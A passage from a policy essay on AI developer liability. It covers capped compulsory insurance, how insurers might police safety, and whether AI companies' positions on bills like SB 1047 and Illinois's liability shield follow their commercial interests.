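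Finding enough insurance would be difficult. Trout suggests that raising a cap above $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful. That amount is 400 times the private cover for a nuclear site, and he accepts that insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money. Developers could share the upper layer, as reactor operators do, but if there were only five of them, each would owe $40 billion. They might have to raise it just after a disaster had caused their share prices to collapse and led governments to shut down their models, whereas a utility can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at another company's plant. The shared layer would be safer if developers paid into it beforehand. For risks that private insurers can't cover, Trout expects the government to provide reinsurance or indemnities.

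### Would insurers police safety?

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to reduce it by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, and refusing cover to those who won't take precautions.

These methods often work badly. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and one that imposes strict rules may lose customers. Trout thinks both problems would disappear if a single pool sold a product that every developer had to buy. Catastrophes are too rare to provide useful statistics, so insurers would also have to study how one might happen and watch their customers closely.

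His evidence comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on liability cover for nuclear plants, sends specialized engineers to inspect them and shares its recommendations with the operators. A separate insurer, which the utilities jointly own, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. In one case, when a utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

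This shows that an industry can discipline its members, but insurance was only partly responsible. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust, and the constant threat of government action. Reactors also change slowly, whereas AI developers release new models every few months, and people qualified to inspect a frontier model could probably earn more building one.

In his 2025 article, Trout asked more generally when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He acknowledged that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. He concluded that insurers could help most with catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the insured company's customers, because a company that harms its own customers already loses business. By that reasoning, insurers could help more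 in the test case or the Tumbler Ridge shooting than in the suicides of ChatGPT's own users.

He doesn't expect the market to realize this potential by itself. He prefers a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. They would buy this cover from a single specialized insurer, ideally one they owned together. He would bar "pure captives", insurers that belong to the one company they cover, because the company would in effect be checking itself. He thinks a broad mandate that let developers choose shallow cover would be worse.

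Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in laws that require developers to buy such insurance, although he says the company did not fund the article. He prefers a single insurer owned by the developers, an arrangement that would not obviously bring his employer business.

An insurer will also police a risk only in proportion to what it might have to pay. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer that covered $500 million, as in nuclear power, would expect to lose $500,000 a year, so it would have little reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on testing models. An insurer that covered $200 billion would expect to lose $200 million a year and would have much more reason to test them.

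### The cap as a subsidy

If a law caps a developer's liability at $200 billion, victims and taxpayers bear the remaining $800 billion of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. If such a catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the cap is in effect a subsidy to the developer worth $800 million a year. The developer then has a reason to build more dangerous models than it would if it bore the whole cost.

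Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If a developer with $100 billion caused $1 trillion in harm, $900 billion would go unpaid even without a cap, so compulsory insurance for $200 billion would double what victims receive. This is a good argument for preferring the cap with compulsory insurance to today's law, but it doesn't justify choosing it over compulsory insurance with a higher cap.

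The table applies several caps to the earlier example. The developer is strictly liable. The insurer charges exactly the expected loss and lowers the premium if the developer takes the precaution.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected yearly cost | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $300 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $100 billion available | $100 million | $50 million | No |
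| Insurance with a $200 billion cap | $200 million | $100 million | No |
| Insurance with an $800 billion cap | $800 million | $400 million | Yes |
| Insurance for the full $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

Lower premiums alone would persuade the developer to take the precaution only if the cap exceeded $600 billion. Trout expects a cap far above $200 billion to make companies cut back their activities rather than take more care, because he doubts that spending more would reduce extreme risks much. If he is right, precautions like the one in the example are rare. Nobody yet has good evidence of what such precautions would cost or how well they would work.

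The insurer could also refuse cover until the developer took the precaution. The insurer would then gain $100 million a year, and the developer would pay the $300 million. If the law required developers to buy cover from that one insurer, they would have to agree. The same power would let the insurer demand precautions that cost more than they were worth to society, which is one argument for letting developers own the insurer.

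Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap and that AI's public benefits justify keeping them affordable. In the example, full cover would cost $1 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to Khaleej Times. But insurers would charge much more than the expected loss for a risk they understand so poorly, and might refuse to sell a trillion dollars of cover at any price. The shortage of insurers willing to provide that much cover is therefore a better reason for a cap than the premium.

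By Trout's reasoning, the cap should be well above what the developer could pay by itself. In 2024, $200 billion was far more than any AI startup had. Anthropic's holdings in June 2026 and the $107.3 billion it raised in November add up to about $239 billion, without subtracting what it spent in between. A $200 billion cap might now reduce what victims could collect from Anthropic, so a cap set in dollars would need to rise as developers grew richer.

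## Whether positions follow commercial interests

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and warned against letting large labs capture their regulators, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Critics of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI have made similar accusations against them.

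Claims that a company's position on liability follows its commercial interests are often too loose to test. If the company supports a rule, critics say it wants to burden its rivals, and if it opposes the rule, they say it wants to save money. An explanation that fits either position can't predict which one the company will take. A fair test is to work out what a company stands to gain or lose, predict its position from that, and only then look at what it did. The simplest version of the theory predicts that every company prefers the liability rule under which it expects to pay least.

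### What each company has at stake

A rich company has more to lose from liability than a poor one, because victims can't collect more than a company has. Releasing open weights adds to a company's liability risk. A leading company also loses more if caution delays a release.

Business customers complicate the prediction. A developer saves money if the law makes its customers pay for harm instead, but that makes its product riskier to buy. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that had to pay for a hospital's mistakes with its model might prefer to run the service itself.

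Investors normally lose at most what they put in, so Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator would owe the families in the test case nothing and would lose money only if their shares fell in value. Transformer pointed out that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI while they presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy". SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI but few, if any, ordinary startups. The two firms therefore had a direct reason to oppose the bill as OpenAI shareholders, but mainly an indirect one as startup backers, which was that Meta and others might stop giving models away. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in a billion-dollar AI company founded by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who wrote an influential article against the bill.

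| | Main stakes | Predicted position | Recorded position | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Shares in OpenAI and in AI startups | Oppose developer liability | Fought SB 1047 and the RAISE Act; wants the law to punish harmful uses | Yes |
| Y Combinator | Shares in OpenAI and in many small startups | Oppose, mildly | Organized a founders' letter against SB 1047 | Yes, but stronger than predicted |
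| Meta | Open weights it can't recall; great wealth | Oppose more strongly than any closed developer | Had "concerns" about SB 1047; defended open models in 2025 | Yes, but weaker than predicted |
| OpenAI | Closed flagship models; an early lead; many users | Seek protection | Opposed SB 1047; sought protection in 2025; backed the Illinois shield, then a law without one | Mostly |
| Google | Closed flagship models; great wealth; many business customers | Oppose, or shift liability to customers | Opposed SB 1047 unless amended; wanted liability to follow control | Yes |
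| Anthropic | Closed models; many business customers; a reputation for caution | Oppose liability and welcome a shield | Proposed liability for weak safety plans in 2024; opposed the Illinois shield in 2026 | No |
| xAI | A late start; plans to train very large models | Oppose | Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047 | No |

The theory correctly predicts the side taken by five of the seven, but guessing that all seven would oppose liability, without knowing anything about weights or shareholdings, would also have been right about five. Sincere belief also predicts what Andreessen Horowitz did, since Marc Andreessen had condemned any slowing of AI before SB 1047 existed.

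How hard each company fought SB 1047 is a better test of whether positions follow commercial interests, and it gives that theory less support. Meta releases its model weights openly, so it had more to fear from the bill's duty of care than closed developers did, yet it recorded only "concerns". Andreessen Horowitz, which could never have been liable to victims under the bill, ran the most intense campaign. Meta may have left the fight to others. Transformer found that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a group that did, though it cautioned that members don't always share a trade group's position.

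### Anthropic and the Illinois shield

Anthropic stood to gain only a little from the liability shield in SB 3444. Even if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of owing $100 billion, the shield would have saved it an average of $100 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of its annualized revenue at the end of October 2026. Other considerations could easily outweigh a saving of that size.

Anthropic may have opposed the Illinois liability shield because it sincerely believes in liability as a deterrent, which it had argued for in 2024. It may also have been protecting its reputation, since it presents itself as the careful company and immunity was unpopular in Illinois. Anthropic also gave up little by opposing the shield, because the bill's sponsor already doubted that it would survive.

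Anthropic may also have wanted to keep its rivals' costs high. Under negligence law, a developer owes damages only if it was careless, so a company that thinks it takes more care than its competitors has a commercial reason to defend that law. If this was the motive, the law was working as intended, because negligence liability is meant to give developers a financial reason to take care.

Support for strict liability would be better evidence of a company's sincerity, because that rule would cost even a careful company money. Anthropic did not ask for strict liability in 2024, and summaries of its 2026 draft bill don't mention it.

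### Musk and SB 1047

Musk endorsed SB 1047 two days before the Assembly passed it. The Senate had already approved an earlier version, so he could not safely assume the bill would fail, although the governor could still veto it.

Elon Musk might have hoped that California's SB 1047 would slow OpenAI and Google while xAI, founded in 2023, caught up. But xAI would have faced the same rules as soon as it trained a large enough model, and the fixed costs of compliance are a greater burden for a smaller company. Supporting the bill would also do little for his reputation among the technology investors who opposed it.

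Sincere concern fits Musk's endorsement of the bill better than commercial interest does. Astral Codex Ten describes him as long interested in AI safety and partly credits the endorsement to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, whose organization co-sponsored the bill. xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed a statement supporting it, and he would have known better than most what it could cost the company.

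This exception is smaller than it looks in the table, because Musk did not discuss damages and SB 1047 gave victims no new right to sue.

### Companies that changed position

Sam Altman asked Congress for AI licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In a letter quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, former employees complained that Altman had often asked for regulation but opposed it once "actual regulation" was on offer. They implied that he had risked little by supporting regulation when no law was close. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because such rules should be federal. Under either explanation, OpenAI would support a distant federal law and oppose an imminent state one.

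In May 2026 OpenAI supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that was about to pass. This counts against the ideas that the company supports only bills it expects to fail and that it firmly objects to state rules. OpenAI may have accepted the best bill available after the liability shield had become unlikely.

Public opinion may be another reason for such changes. In Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, said some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". Blaettler is a political opponent, but OpenAI did have a reason to look responsible, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On November 30 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic again called for tighter guardrails (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI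 Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*), though a company can want guardrails and still not want to compensate victims.

Anthropic also changed its position. In 2024 it proposed liability for weak safety plans, and in 2026 it proposed mandatory testing that would leave liability unchanged. Commercial interest could explain the change, because Anthropic had become far richer and so had more to lose from a verdict against it. Greater knowledge could also explain it, because Anthropic's 2024 argument for relying on liability weakens as companies and governments learn which precautions work.

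Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, writing that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability". thezvi replied that the bill's limits on the government's power to block models looked like a choice to put Anthropic's business interests first. That criticism concerns preventing a catastrophe rather than liability for one.

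Bessent's charge is therefore fair when applied to OpenAI, but the evidence doesn't support it for Anthropic. Amodei's September essay did ask for a waiver, but FedScoop quotes it as covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Letting companies talk to each other would not block the families' suit.

### Rules that only incumbents can afford

Economists say a company is "raising rivals' costs" when it tries to make business more expensive for its competitors, even at some expense to itself. Suppose a rule requires audits and paperwork that cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, but half of revenue for a startup that brings in $20 million. If the startup closes and its former customers bring the larger company $30 million in extra profit, the larger company gains $20 million after subtracting its own compliance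 costs.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes the general point that large companies can better afford compliance because much of its cost is fixed. It warns that the regulation Google's and OpenAI's chief executives were then requesting could entrench their companies.

The usual reply is that the bills exempt small companies. California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and Anthropic's draft impose their main duties only on companies far larger than the startup in the example. The startup would pay nothing, and the larger company would lose $10 million a year and gain no customers. SB 1047 protected small organizations less well because it had no revenue threshold.

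Thresholds protect most startups, but the rules can still favor some large companies over others. A developer that already runs expensive tests loses little when the law requires them, while a large rival that has skipped them must start paying for them. Thresholds also don't help small companies that depend on free models. Kahn notes that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, which would help closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models, and OpenAI would benefit commercially if legislators restricted them, though it is not known to have asked for strict liability.

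Liability for damages affects competition differently than paperwork does. Suppose every developer has one chance in a thousand each year of causing the $3 billion catastrophe. A company that can pay in full expects to lose $3 million a year, but a startup with $50 million expects to lose only $50,000, because it would go bankrupt before paying more. So liability alone is a poor way to keep startups out of the market. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would work much better, because the startup would have to pay a premium of about $3 million a year too. Anthropic did not ask for compulsory insurance in 2024.

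### What counts as regulatory capture

People in this debate often use "regulatory capture" to mean any law that a company likes. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it more strictly as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a law that profits Anthropic is not capture if the public benefits too. Immunity that companies won by lobbying would be capture if it harmed the public, even though immunity loosens rules rather than tightening them.

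*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can begin. Lawmakers know they don't understand the technology, so they seek advice from dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Hawley preferred lawsuits to a new agency because of this risk. In a lawsuit, plaintiffs can hire their own experts and demand the company's documents.

Companies also have an interest in accusing each other of regulatory capture. The post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses that name for the tactic of warning of capture to defeat a regulation. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations that serve the accuser's interests are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

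Astral Codex Ten argued that opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta proved that SB 1047 was not a plot by the big AI companies. Their opposition is strong evidence against a joint plan, but it doesn't establish why Anthropic gave the bill late and qualified support. A law can also entrench large companies that opposed it.

### Studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13. Most worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said AI companies had no reason to try it because they had not yet succeeded commercially.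 That reason no longer applies to companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

Most of these experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They gave informed opinions before most of the fights over liability, and those opinions don't measure how much influence any company had.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 examples in 100 news articles published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The method shows which arguments and tactics appear in the press, but not whether the arguments are correct, and a company that says a particular rule would stifle innovation may be right.

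Public comments show more directly what companies tell regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for input about AI to see whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators. Companies could still have influence in private meetings, which the experts in the earlier interviews considered important.

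*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) comes closer to testing whether positions follow commercial interests because it compares many organizations' views on the AI Act. It found that business and other groups differed more in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This is consistent with commercial interest, since businesses there have more money at stake, but they may also know more about AI or believe more in its benefits.

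Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' evaluation and alignment techniques also serve to influence the law. In a negligence case, for example, a developer might present its own tests as the industry's standard of care, and a jury might accept them if nobody else had proposed better ones.

None of the five studies is specifically about liability, so they are more useful for understanding how companies seek influence than for deciding who should pay after a catastrophe.

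### Employees who disagreed with their employers

People who work for the same company can reach opposite conclusions. In September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed the statement for SB 1047 that Keele supported, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* lists 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

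Any signers who owned shares in their employers had a financial reason to stay silent, but they also stood to gain from the bill's whistleblower protections. The 37 signers were volunteers, so their views are not reliable evidence of what most of their colleagues thought. The statement asked for tests and reasonable safeguards rather than larger damages.

OpenAI's staff later objected to its president's politics. In May 2026 they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links to Leading the Future, which the Brockmans had helped fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, had told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading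 the Future deny that the company gave money. Leamer's message is better evidence of how an insider saw the relationship than of whether the company gave money.

Staff protests led Brockman to abandon his second donation, as *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) documents from internal messages. Seven OpenAI employees gave to Guardrails Alliance, including one who gave $200,000, according to Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, a Swedish report that cites Wired. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations aligned with Anthropic's side.

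Pressure from employees makes it harder to tell whether a company's position reflects belief or commercial interest. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading the revolt at their companies. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so if those researchers sincerely want stricter rules, their employers have a commercial reason to support such rules, whatever their executives believe.

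### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Even if all seven positions in the table followed perfectly from profit, that would not settle whether the families in the test case should be able to sue. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks gave up roughly $20 million of shares in an AI company after critics of SB 1047 called them a conflict of interest. Giving up the shares did not make his arguments for the bill any better or worse.

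Parties with a commercial interest also find real mistakes. The California Chamber of Commerce had members to protect when it criticized SB 1047's exemption for safe models, but the flaw it found was real. Lawyers who represent injured people profit from lawsuits, but their objections to immunity may also be right.

A company's motive matters more when outsiders can't easily check its claims. Anyone can read a statute to check Andreessen Horowitz's claim that large cyberattacks are already crimes. It is harder to check a developer's estimate of what a safeguard would cost or how often its model refuses dangerous requests, so outsiders should trust those figures less if the developer gains from them. They can give more weight to an admission that could hurt the company in court, such as OpenAI's June 2026 report on biological threats.
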